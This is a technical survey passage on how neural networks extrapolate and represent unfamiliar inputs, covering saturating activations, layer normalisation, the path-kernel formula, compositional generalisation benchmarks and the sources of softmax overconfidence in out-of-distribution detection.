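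Data from a limited range cannot determine how a function continues outside that range unless the architecture, the training method or the form of the input restricts the possibilities. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) notes that for any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree to any chosen tolerance inside the window and differ arbitrarily outside it.

The paper's example is a network that learns sin(x) from values of x between −π and π. If the network receives the pair (sin x, cos x) instead of x, every x outside that range maps to a point on the same circle as the training inputs. Converting x to this pair is a projection in the broad sense. It is the right response for a function that repeats, but would be wrong for x², which does not.

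*Into the danger zone* (2026) cites growing evidence from scientific computing that trained networks often generalise much further from their data than worst-case guarantees imply, and examines which assumptions about the target make this possible.

### Networks that level off

Other activation functions flatten out instead of rising forever. Tanh, for example, always outputs a value between −1 and 1. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) that along any direction from the origin, the output of a tanh network approaches a constant that depends only on the direction. The same is true of the network's internal representation, so moving the input further out eventually barely changes that representation.

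The constant can be far from any target value in the training data. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² between −3 and 3 with a network of sigmoid units, whose outputs also flatten out. The network's predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest target value in training was 9. These plateaus therefore differ from the optimal constant solution associated with shrinkage.

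A network of units using GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU and common in transformers, can keep rising on both sides, even though a single unit rises on one side and flattens out on the other. In Rocha and colleagues' experiment with 64 GELU units and the same target, 34 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. The first group kept rising on the right, with a slope of 5.50, and the second on the left, with a slope of −5.93. At x = 200, the network's output was about 1,100, while the true value was 40,000.

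Layer normalisation has a larger effect. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying the vector by ten leaves the result unchanged. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that in the NTK regime, a single such layer anywhere in a fully connected network keeps the average output over random initialisations within a fixed bound, however far away the input is. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The same difference appeared in small real networks trained on a sine wave, a line and a parabola. Networks without the layer continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off.

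Levelling off prevents extreme outputs, but it also prevents a network from extrapolating even a straight line correctly. The guarantee depends on training as well as architecture. Ziomek and colleagues showed that some networks with layer normalisation have weights that fit the training data equally well but still produce arbitrarily large outputs. Transformers normally contain layer normalisation, so the results for plain ReLU networks do not carry over to them directly.

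### Predictions as sums over training examples

A formula from Pedro Domingos's *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) connects a network's output to its training data through the training process. When gradient descent adjusts the parameters to fit a training example xₙ, it also changes the output at other inputs. The size of the change at x depends on

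K_t(x, xₙ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xₙ)

where ∇f(x) lists how strongly the output at x responds to each parameter at time t during training. K_t is large if a parameter change that raises the output at xₙ also raises it at x. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives the path-kernel formula:

f_T(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ K_t(x, xₙ) ℓ′ₙ(t) dt

Here f₀(x) and f_T(x) are the network's outputs before and after training, N is the number of training examples, and the integral runs over training time. ℓ′ₙ(t) is the derivative of the loss on example n with respect to the network's output. For squared error, it is proportional to the prediction minus the correct value, so an example contributes most while the prediction is far from the correct value.

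The formula resembles a kernel machine, which, as *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) explains, compares a new input with each training example and weights the examples accordingly. The formula is still compatible with unlimited extrapolation, because the examples' contributions can have any size and either sign, so their sum need not be an average of training outputs. The one-parameter model f(x) = wx shows this when it starts at w = 0 and is trained on a single example with input 1 and correct output 2. Its gradient with respect to w is x, so K_t(x, 1) = x throughout training. Training ends at w = 2, and the example's contribution to the output at x is 2x. At x = 10 it contributes 20, ten times the only training output.

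The formula implies that training can change the output at x only through overlap between the gradient at x and the gradients at the training examples. If the gradient at x is perpendicular to all of the others throughout training, the output at x stays at its random initial value.

Nearby inputs can have dissimilar gradients. In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) trained a classifier to separate points on a circle from points inside it. For several chosen points, the 100 nearest training points by ordinary distance came from both classes, but after training, the 100 with the most similar gradients were mostly from the chosen point's class. In a network trained on handwritten digits, gradient similarity between digits and images of the letters M, N, U, V and A was uniformly low. By this measure, the network did not match the letters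 to any particular digit's training examples.

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained networks of six ReLU units on the line y = 2x + 1, with inputs from 0 to 1.98. When every unit's threshold started at 1, the test error fell steadily. In a second run, one threshold started at 2, so that unit stayed off during training and received no updates. Beyond x = 2 it switched on and added an untrained contribution, and the test error remained higher. This is an off-subspace departure in the hidden layer's representation, because an entry that was zero for every training input becomes positive.

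The original formula assumes infinitely small training steps. Guo and colleagues extended it to methods that use random batches of examples and steps of finite size, including the widely used optimiser Adam. Their version gives the average output over the randomness of training, with an error that shrinks with the step size. The proofs also require smooth networks, and ReLU networks are smooth only between the points where units switch. Calculating K_t requires the parameters from throughout training, so the formula is more useful for explaining a prediction afterwards than for forecasting where a network will map a new input.

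### Symbols that training cannot tell apart

Some rules do not extend to new inputs because nothing in the training data distinguishes the right answer from the wrong one. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, consider a learner told that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad. Most people would conclude that YY is good and YZ is bad.

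Write L(D, w) for the rating that a learner gives to word w after training on data D. Let τ be the operation that swaps Y and Z whenever either is the second letter, so τ(YY) = YZ. The theorem needs two conditions:

1. The data do not change under the swap: τ(D) = D. This holds because the training words contain neither Y nor Z.
2. The learner does not change either: if one applies the swap to both the training data and the test word, the rating stays the same, so L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

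The proof takes one line:

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w)

The first step uses the first condition, and the second step uses the second. When w = YY, the learner must give YZ and YY the same rating.

Whether a neural network meets the second condition depends on how the letters are encoded. In one-hot encoding, each letter has its own input number, which is 1 when the letter is present and 0 otherwise. The numbers for Y and Z are 0 throughout training because neither letter appears, so the data provide no information for adjusting the weights attached to them. Brugiapaglia and colleagues proved that networks trained by standard gradient descent from suitable random starting weights meet the condition under one-hot encoding, and under any other encoding that gives the letters perpendicular vectors of equal length. Because the starting weights are random, the two ratings are equal only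 in distribution. A particular network may rate YY above YZ by chance, but networks show no systematic preference over many runs.

They tested this with networks of one to three hidden layers, trained on the 24 doubled words from AA to XX and 48 mismatched words. Over 40 runs, networks with one-hot or random perpendicular encodings learned the training words almost perfectly but showed no sign of applying the rule to Y and Z. With a third encoding, which set three of 26 numbers to 1 for each letter, the networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY but still did not learn the rule fully. Under this encoding, a new letter can share 1s with familiar letters, so training has already adjusted some of the weights it uses.

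## Controlled tests in which the true factors are known

It is hard to say where an encoder should place an unfamiliar image when the images are ordinary photographs. For example, an airplane has no correct position among the vectors of cats and dogs. Researchers can avoid this problem by using images that a computer program generates from a few numbers, called factors of variation, such as an object's size, position, rotation and colour. They can leave some values or combinations out of the training set, then check whether the trained encoder correctly represents images that contain them.

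### How a read-out separates the responses

The check requires a read-out, a function that estimates each factor from the representation. The read-out can be a small network trained on top of an already trained encoder, or the output layer of a network trained to predict the factors directly.

Suppose the training images show objects of sizes 1 to 6, equally often, and a test image shows an object of size 8. A read-out of 8 means the encoder has extrapolated correctly. A read-out of 6 means it has projected the image onto the nearest familiar size. A read-out of 3.5, the average training size, is regression to the mean. The encoder may have placed the image among medium-sized objects, or the representation may have shrunk, which would also produce 3.5 because that is the optimal constant solution when training minimises squared error.

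Errors on withheld cases can come from the read-out rather than the encoder. In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested this by giving their read-out network the true factors instead of a representation, and it predicted withheld cases almost perfectly. This control applies only to representations that match the factors except in order and sign. If the encoder represents a factor on a nonlinear scale, the read-out may still cause some of the error.

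### Values outside the training range

Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 networks, using 17 approaches, on four datasets:

- dSprites contains simple black-and-white shapes that vary in five factors.
- Shapes3D shows an object in a coloured room, with six factors.
- MPI3D-Real consists of photographs of objects on a robotic finger, with seven factors.
- CelebGlow contains faces from a generative network, which vary in smile, age and blondness.

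The researchers trained on about 30% of the images in each dataset. In the interpolation split, they withheld values at intervals within each factor's range. In MPI3D, for example, they withheld positions 5, 15, 24 and 34 on axes that run from 0 to 39. In the extrapolation split, they withheld the top of the range, such as positions 36 to 39. In the recombination split, they withheld only combinations of values. Every MPI3D training image had a position between 0 and 5 on at least one of the two axes, while test images had higher positions on both. A random split provided the baseline.

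The score for each factor is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the factor)

A perfect read-out scores 1, and a negative score means the squared error exceeds the factor's variance in the full dataset. The table gives scores, multiplied by 100, for two versions of the image network ResNet-50. One started from random weights and the other from weights trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet.

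| Dataset | Starting weights | Random | Recombination | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | random | 93 | 57 | 82 | 57 |
| dSprites | pretrained | 94 | 50 | 83 | 62 |
| Shapes3D | random | 100 | 100 | 99 | 63 |
| Shapes3D | pretrained | 100 | 100 | 99 | 46 |
| CelebGlow | random | 99 | 80 | 89 | 49 |
| CelebGlow | pretrained | 98 | 77 | 87 | 50 |
| MPI3D-Real | random | 100 | 26 | 29 | 22 |
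| MPI3D-Real | pretrained | 100 | 24 | 44 | 54 |

Networks score below 100 even on the random split of dSprites, because some rotations produce identical images. A square, for example, looks the same after a quarter turn. When the researchers limited rotations to less than 90 degrees, most networks scored close to 100 on the random split, but their scores still dropped sharply on the other splits.

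Shapes3D was much easier than MPI3D. Schott and colleagues suggest this is because the floor, walls and object stay in nearly the same place, so a network can read a colour from a fixed spot. In MPI3D, it must first find the robotic finger. MPI3D's use of real photographs does not seem to explain the difference, since a synthetic version gave similar results.

Pretraining had no consistent effect. It raised the extrapolation score on MPI3D from 22 to 54 but lowered it on Shapes3D from 63 to 46, with large differences between runs. The pretrained networks had already been trained on many other photographs, so a value withheld from the later training set was not necessarily new to them. These networks date from 2021, and larger pretrained encoders may behave differently.

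### Which way the errors go

To find out whether wrong predictions fell back towards the training data, Schott and colleagues computed the ratio

r = |prediction − training mean| / |true value − training mean|

for factors outside the training range. In the example with sizes 1 to 6, the true size of 8 lies 4.5 above the mean. Correct extrapolation gives r = 1, a prediction of 6 gives 2.5/4.5 = 0.56, and a prediction of 3.5 gives 0. Few of the ratios from the supervised and pretrained networks reached 1. The researchers concluded that the networks tend to predict values from the familiar range and regress towards the training mean.

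On its own, a ratio between 0 and 1 rules out full extrapolation but not partial extrapolation. For example, a prediction of 7 has a ratio of 0.78, even though it lies beyond every training size.

A second measurement fits the researchers' conclusion better. On dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, predictions for out-of-range factors had a correlation of −0.48 or lower with the true values. Partial extrapolation should produce a positive correlation, and a read-out that stayed at the nearest familiar value would not vary with the true value. A negative correlation suggests that predictions moved back into the familiar range as the true value moved further out. Different networks also made similar errors, with correlations of at least 0.57 between their predictions. On CelebGlow, however, some networks' predictions had a weak positive correlation with the true values.

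When only one factor was out of range, the networks predicted the other factors almost as well as on the random split, though less consistently. For example, a network might misjudge the size of an unusually large heart but still locate it correctly. This is evidence against the whole representation shrinking, which would have pulled the predictions for every factor towards the mean.

These results are consistent with the linear continuation of ReLU networks, which occurs when an input moves ever further along one straight line. Enlarging or moving an object doesn't do this, because it changes which pixels the object covers.

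### Keeping relations and discarding absolute values

*Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (Webb, Dulberg and colleagues, 2020) used visual analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", which depend only on how objects compare with one another. The objects were green squares that varied in brightness, size and position, and the network had to pick D from seven candidates. The researchers divided the 42 levels of each factor into six bands of seven. They trained the network on the first region, which contained small, dim squares at the upper left, and tested it on five regions progressively further away.

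Their method, temporal context normalization, acts on the representations of the four objects in an analogy. For each entry z of the representation, it computes

normalised z = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that entry over the four objects, and γ and β are learned constants.

Suppose one entry equals an object's size, and a training analogy has sizes 1, 3, 2 and 4. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the normalised values are −1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and 1.34. A test analogy with sizes 31, 33, 32 and 34 gives the same four values. The normalisation maps an unfamiliar analogy onto a familiar one while keeping the differences that determine the answer.

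The encoder must still respond to size outside the training range. If its output stopped changing at size 7, it would give all four large squares the same value, and the normalisation would have no differences to preserve. Webb and colleagues trained the encoder together with the normalisation, expecting this to encourage suitable representations in the earlier layers too. They report considerably better extrapolation than with several alternatives, including batch normalisation, layer normalisation and dropout.

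In a second task, a network predicted the next image of a square that moved and changed size. Training squares were 3 to 13 pixels wide and test squares 13 to 31. The researchers normalised the representations before prediction, which removed the absolute size and left the network to handle only relative changes. Drawing the square requires its absolute size, so they restored it by multiplying the network's output by σ and adding μ before decoding.

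### Familiar values in unfamiliar combinations

One might expect an encoder that has learned about squares and about positions to be able to represent a square in any position. One proposed solution is a disentangled representation, which tracks separate factors in separate entries. To represent a square on the right, the encoder would then need only a familiar shape value and a familiar position value.

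When an autoencoder draws such an image wrongly, the encoder may have given it the wrong representation, or the decoder may have drawn the wrong picture from a correct one. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) criticises earlier tests for examining only the decoder's pictures, which do not show what the encoder represents.

In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) examined the representations directly. They used variational autoencoders, whose encoders map each image to a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. The training data excluded squares on the right side of the image in dSprites, pill shapes in blue and purple hues in Shapes3D, and cylinders in the upper half of the vertical range in MPI3D. It still included those shapes at other positions or hues, and other shapes at the excluded positions and hues.

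To encourage disentanglement, the researchers gave the network two images and an instruction, such as "redraw the first with the shape of the second". The models they examined most closely typically scored above 0.95 out of 1 for disentanglement.

The encoders nevertheless misplaced the withheld combinations. In dSprites and Shapes3D, the clouds shifted to overlap those of familiar combinations. The decoder usually drew the right position or colour but the wrong shape, such as an ellipse instead of a square on the right. This is projection in the broad sense, because the encoder placed the new image among the training representations but got one of its factors wrong. In MPI3D, the shift was smaller, but the clouds became more variable.

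*Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) describes a similar pattern on Shapes3D. Its baseline models usually reproduced the colour of a withheld combination but often drew the shape that had accompanied that colour in training.

Montero and colleagues used two further experiments to isolate the encoder. In the first, they removed the decoder and trained the encoder to output the true factors. Its outputs for withheld combinations still shifted towards familiar ones. In the second, they trained a complete autoencoder on every combination, froze its decoder, and retrained the encoder with some combinations missing. The decoder could reconstruct all the images correctly, but the failures remained.

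### Why some combinations are harder

The same kinds of model succeeded when the withheld combinations involved factors that affect different parts of the image. Montero and colleagues removed certain pairings of floor and wall colour from Shapes3D, and the encoder still placed images with those pairings correctly. It also succeeded with new pairings of object shape and background colour in MPI3D. In these cases, the encoder can infer each factor from a separate set of pixels.

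Shape and position interact, because together they determine whether a given pixel belongs to the object. Montero and colleagues argue that the models learned to associate images with factor values without learning how the factors combine to produce an image. They also considered whether shape was difficult because it is categorical instead of continuous. CascadeVAE, a model with categorical entries, also failed on new combinations of shape and position, which counts against that explanation.

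The distinction may explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Schott and colleagues found almost perfect recombination on Shapes3D, but their split withheld no combinations involving shape. Montero and colleagues withheld combinations of shape and colour from the same dataset, and their models failed.

Later work has solved part of the problem. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tests Slot Attention, a model that represents each object in an image with its own vector. The model succeeded on new combinations of shape and colour in Shapes3D, where earlier models had failed. It failed on dSprites when the training data left out half of the heart's rotations. There the encoder seemed to identify the shape and rotation correctly, but the decoder failed to draw them. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still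 describes interacting factors as hard for existing approaches.

Researchers still disagree about the value of disentanglement. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* reports that more disentangled encoders represented new combinations better. Schott and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between disentanglement and read-out scores, but their disentangled models scored lower overall than networks trained directly on the factors. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites studies on both sides and notes that the benefits appear in specific settings.

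### Gaps that an encoder fills correctly

An encoder can sometimes correctly place inputs from a large region missing from its training data. Montero and colleagues trained a model on images of a single circle that never appeared in the middle. The encoder still put circles from the middle in the right part of latent space. They then used two shapes, a square and a triangle, and withheld only squares from the middle. This time the encoder misplaced the central squares, even though the same kind of decoder had worked with circles.

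Peterfreund, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *LOCA*, provide a more precise example with points instead of images. They took 2,000 points from a frame around the edge of a square with sides of length 1. The frame was 0.1 wide, so the empty middle covered 64% of the area. A fixed formula distorted each point (a, b) into

(a + b³, −a + b³)

and the encoder had to recover the original layout from the distorted points.

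The training data also included a "burst" of 200 slightly shifted copies of each point. A burst is a round cloud of known width in the original square, but the distortion stretches it. The encoder was trained to restore each burst's round shape and original width, while a decoder reconstructed the distorted points so that no information was lost. The bursts provided information about local distances, but only within or very near the frame.

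After training, the researchers compared distances between encoded points with the true distances. Their measure of squared mismatch was about 0.0001 on the frame, in the empty middle and just outside the frame. The encoder therefore continued the layout correctly across the wide gap in the middle. The test outside the frame was much less demanding because it extended only 0.025 beyond the square.

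The geometry of this problem made the middle easier to fill in than it looks. If u and v are the distorted coordinates, the original coordinates are a = (u − v)/2 and b = ((u + v)/2)^(1/3), so each depends on only one quantity, u − v or u + v. Every value of these quantities that occurs in the middle also occurs somewhere on the frame, so the missing points were new combinations of familiar values. The result does not show that an image encoder would fill a similar gap when factors such as shape and position interact.

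### Training the encoder on recombined factors

An encoder can also learn from new combinations that the model generates itself. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, studied autoencoders that represent an image as a list of slots, one for each object. Their decoder is additive, meaning that it draws each slot separately and adds the results:

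f(z) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + …

where zₖ is the k-th slot and φₖ draws it. Suppose training includes a red square beside a green circle and a blue triangle beside a yellow star, but never the square with the triangle. If the decoder has learned to draw both objects correctly, it can draw the new pair, because neither drawing depends on the other slot.

The encoder has no such guarantee. Ordinary training requires it to reverse the decoder only on training images, so it may misread the new pair. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore added a compositional consistency loss:

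L = average of ‖g(f(z′)) − z′‖²

where g is the encoder, f is the decoder and z′ is a recombined list of slots. Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder turns two training images into slots.
2. The training program builds z′ by picking each slot at random from one image or the other.
3. The decoder draws an image from z′.
4. The encoder processes that image, and the loss penalises any difference between the new slots and z′.

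The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder represents every combination correctly if it reduces both this loss and the reconstruction error to zero. The training data must include every configuration of each object, and each pixel may depend on only one object at a time.

They tested the method on images of two objects that never overlapped, training on only a diagonal strip of the possible combinations. The table shows R² on combinations outside the strip for versions of Slot Attention, all of which scored 0.99 inside it.

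| Version | Factors read from the slots | Reconstructed image |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder and consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, with fixed starting slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Most of the improvement in the slots came with the consistency loss. An additive decoder alone made little difference, as one would expect if the encoder was the main obstacle. The last change, which removed the usual randomness from Slot Attention's slot initialisation, mainly improved the reconstructed images.

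The method trains the encoder on the new combinations, so it does not show that an encoder can handle them without that training. It also recombines only values already in the training data, so it would not produce an object of size 8 from objects of sizes 1 to 6. Wiedemer and colleagues note that the theory excludes interactions between objects, such as one hiding another, and that random recombination could produce implausible images, for example by combining two backgrounds.

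*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) applies the same consistency loss to time series such as energy and heart recordings. It explains another model's predictions using a sparse autoencoder, which represents each input with a few active features from a large set. The loss trains the encoder on new combinations of those features.

One experiment trained TimeSAE on the energy dataset ETTh1 and tested it on ETTh2, another energy dataset from a different country. The score for how well its explanations identified the relevant parts of the series fell from 0.741 to 0.641, while the score of TimeX++, the best competing method in that comparison, fell from 0.719 to 0.628. TimeSAE stayed slightly ahead, but by this measure it lost about as much as TimeX++.

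Oublal and colleagues credit the consistency loss for the system's robustness to shifted data. They have little direct evidence for this, because they removed the loss only in an experiment on FreqShapes, an artificial dataset, without a comparable shift. Removing it lowered their measure of faithfulness by 24.1%. Faithfulness here is how much the explained model's prediction changes when the features identified as relevant are switched off, so the result does not show where the encoder places shifted inputs. The proof by Wiedemer and colleagues does not cover this system either, because the system's decoder includes terms that combine several features.

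## Image benchmarks: overlap compared with extrapolation

Ordinary photographs are not labeled with their true factors, so a read-out cannot show whether an encoder has placed them correctly. Researchers can still ask why a classifier is as confident about an unfamiliar photograph as about a familiar one. The unfamiliar photograph's representation may lie among the training representations, or outside them in a region where softmax confidence is also high.

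In 2021, Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each of these contributes. They started from published results on image benchmarks, where softmax confidence detected unfamiliar inputs with an AUROC of about 75% to 99%, and methods designed for the purpose typically added only 1 to 5 points. These results were puzzling because many researchers had held that softmax confidence cannot detect unfamiliar inputs, which would imply an AUROC of 50%.

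### Dividing up the missing AUROC

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets in turn: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. The other four datasets served as the unfamiliar images. For each image, they computed three scores from the last hidden layer:

- the entropy of the class probabilities
- the same entropy after multiplying the representation by 0.1
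- the negative log density under a Gaussian mixture fitted to the training representations

The second score deals with saturation, in which the computer rounds the highest probability to exactly 1 for many images and can no longer rank them. Writing A for the AUROC of a score, the researchers divided the shortfall from 100% as follows:

saturation = A(scaled entropy) − A(entropy)

extrapolation = A(density) − A(scaled entropy)

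overlap = 100% − A(density)

If the density estimate detects more unfamiliar inputs than softmax confidence does, the extra inputs should have vectors that lie outside the training clusters but far from any class boundary. Pearce and colleagues attribute its remaining misses to overlap between the vectors of unfamiliar inputs and those of the training data.

"Extrapolation" here covers any vector that leaves the clusters without losing confidence, including one outside the subspace, such as (4, 0.5, 3) in the example with cats and dogs. It also includes the effect of ambiguous training images. If some familiar images could belong to either of two classes, the classifier is rightly unsure about them, so an unfamiliar image must get even lower confidence to stand out.

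The table gives the results in percentage points, averaged over the four unfamiliar datasets and five training runs. Saturation cost nothing in these networks.

| Training data | A(entropy) | A(density) | Lost to extrapolation | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
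| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The published table lists overlap on CIFAR-10 as 0.7, which must be a misprint for 10.7, because 100 minus 89.3 is 10.7 and only that figure gives the published mean of 7.4. The caption also lists saturation as the main cause of failure, but the saturation column contains only zeros.

On average, overlap caused a larger loss than extrapolation. Pearce and colleagues believed this went against common intuition in the field. But the average depends heavily on CIFAR-100. Without it, the two losses are almost equal, at 4.9 points for overlap and 4.7 for extrapolation. Overlap was small for the two datasets of greyscale images and larger for the three datasets of colour photographs.

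Results varied between pairs of datasets. When the Fashion-MNIST network received CIFAR-100 photographs, softmax entropy reached an AUROC of 81.9% and the density estimate 97.6%. Most of these photographs therefore had vectors outside the clothing clusters, even though the classifier was often confident about them. When the CIFAR-100 network received handwritten digits, the density estimate reached only 80.1%. Digits look nothing like CIFAR-100 photographs, so a large visible difference between datasets does not guarantee that their representations are easy to separate.

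Pearce and colleagues repeated the analysis with EfficientNet-B1, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, which they fine-tuned on satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers or beans. Softmax entropy averaged 99.5% and the density estimate 100.0%, so almost nothing was lost to either cause. Pretraining may explain this, but the network and datasets had also changed. Telling flowers from satellite images may be easier than telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

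### Deep networks as filters

Pearce and colleagues use their account of a deep network as a filter to explain why softmax confidence works at all. An unfamiliar image may contain few of the features that distinguish the classes, or it may contain them in unusual combinations. The effect on the prediction follows from writing the logit of class i, without its bias, as

logit = ‖wᵢ‖ · ‖z‖ · cos θᵢ

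where z is the representation, wᵢ is the class's weight vector and θᵢ is the angle between them. A vector with few of the expected features is short, which shrinks the gaps between the logits. An unusual combination of features points away from all the weight vectors, so even the largest cosine is small.

Individual images given to a small network trained on three kinds of digit illustrate both effects. Six digits had vectors with lengths from 8.1 to 10.0, a largest cosine of about 0.65, and softmax confidence that rounded to 1. Four pictures of clothing had vectors with lengths from 1.3 to 3.9. Three of them had a largest cosine below 0.3 and confidence between 0.56 and 0.68. The fourth had a largest cosine of 0.58, close to the digits' values, and confidence of 0.994, even though its vector was less than half as long as theirs.

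The arrangement of the weight vectors also matters. Pearce and colleagues found that in trained networks these vectors have similar lengths and point in roughly evenly spaced directions, about 120 degrees apart when there are three classes. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this arrangement minimises the training loss. It also leaves a large low-confidence region between the classes where unfamiliar images can land.

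They tested the effect of spacing by fixing the head's weights in advance and training only the rest of the network. The task was to classify three kinds of digit, with clothing as the unfamiliar images. An ordinary trainable head gave an AUROC of 98.6%, and a fixed head with evenly spaced weights gave 98.9%. Three uneven arrangements gave between 69.5% and 73.6%. In one of these, two weight vectors pointed in opposite directions and the third lay halfway between them. Every network classified at least 99.2% of the digits correctly, so the difference was not visible in accuracy. Because the encoder was trained separately with each head, the experiment does not separate the head's direct effect on AUROC from the effect of changes in the representations.

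In another experiment, researchers trained a network on MNIST digits reduced to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels, then gave it about 100 million random patterns to see which pass through the filter most easily. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but contained shapes resembling the digits they were assigned to. This supports the filter account, although 100 million is a tiny fraction of the 2⁸¹ possible patterns, and random pixels are a much easier test than photographs of other objects.

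Depth seems to strengthen the filter. As networks grew from 2 to 10 convolutional layers, accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST soon stopped improving, but OOD detection kept improving. Pearce and colleagues suggest that units in deeper layers respond to larger parts of an object, which an unfamiliar image is less likely to contain.

### How overlap produces overconfidence

A filter also responds to any unfamiliar image that contains the features it selects. When Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three clothing classes that included ankle boots, it consistently mapped handwritten digits to the boots. Four example digits all received a confidence that rounded to 1. Their vectors had lengths between 5.6 and 11.8, similar to the clothing's range of 5.9 to 11.3. The high confidence therefore did not require a vector far beyond the training data.

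Feature overlap leads to overconfidence because training pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 for most training images, and an unfamiliar image whose features fall among theirs gets the same high confidence. Unlike extrapolation, overlap cannot raise confidence above the level of the training data, but that level is usually high enough to cause a confident mistake.

Images that look nothing alike can have overlapping representations. In *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020) altered a chest X-ray, a lung scan and random noise until their representations in ImageNet classifiers almost matched those of chosen photographs.

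Overlap also occurs without deliberate alteration. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The task did not require the network to learn what separates a dog from a cat. In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the dogs almost entirely covered the cats, and Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 53.7%. Both results are consistent with complete overlap, but a two-dimensional plot and a single distance measure cannot prove it.

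A classifier can have low confidence on an image that overlaps its training data, since some training images lie close to a boundary between classes. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and Li and colleagues found that classifiers are less confident about these than about other familiar images. When they used only such photographs as the familiar images, softmax-based scores distinguished them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. A low confidence score for an unfamiliar image may therefore look like the score for a familiar image with several possible labels.

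### Is the remainder really overlap?

Pearce and colleagues count as overlap whatever their density estimate fails to detect, assuming that their Gaussian mixture approximates the true density well. They tested many settings, including the number of components and the shape of the clusters, and chose those with the highest AUROC on the task. This tuning used the unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. It probably raised the density score and so lowered the estimate of overlap.

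Even the exact density of the training data can rank images differently from the best possible score, which is the ratio of the density of unfamiliar vectors to that of familiar ones. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, both with a standard deviation of 1. Familiar values are centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2. The density of familiar values is the same at −2 and 2, although −2 is much more likely to be familiar.

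| Score | AUROC | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Exact density of familiar values | 85.5% | 14.5 points |
| Best possible score | 92.1% | 7.9 points |

By Pearce and colleagues' method, 14.5 points would count as overlap, but only 7.9 points are unavoidable for a detector that ranks values of this kind.

Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch in real representations. They fitted one Gaussian per class to ImageNet representations from a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the measured shape of each cluster with a sphere. As they did this, the Gaussians' fit to the familiar data steadily worsened, but OOD detection steadily improved.

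In two pairs of datasets in Pearce and colleagues' results, the remainder is clearly too large to be overlap alone, because other scores computed from the same representation did better than the density estimate. For the CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the density estimate reached 74.7% and softmax entropy 76.3%. For the SVHN network with Fashion-MNIST, the density estimate reached 95.6%, softmax entropy 97.5%, and vector length alone 98.6%. Overlap in the second pair can therefore explain at most 1.4 of the 4.4 points that the density estimate missed. In general, the overlap column gives an upper limit, and some of the loss comes from vectors that a better score could have separated.

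### Classifiers that are allowed to see both groups

A more direct test is to train a second classifier to tell familiar representations from unfamiliar ones. This can show whether the representation contains a usable difference, though the classifier could not serve as a real detector because it needs examples of the unfamiliar images.

Li and colleagues tested four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and two vision transformers (which divide an image into patches and process them together). They trained a linear classifier to separate the representations of familiar and unfamiliar images, then measured its AUROC on new images. They called the shortfall from 100% the error from indistinguishable features. On the harder datasets, a clear shortfall remained even though the linear classifier had been trained on both kinds of image.

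Ordinary detectors did even worse, mainly because they gave weight to directions in which the two groups did not differ. When Li and colleagues limited Mahalanobis distance to the most useful main directions of variation, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap to the linear classifier. But the useful directions varied from one unfamiliar dataset to another. Directions that helped detect new ImageNet-like classes made it harder to detect textures and wildlife photographs, so familiar data alone is not enough to choose the right ones.

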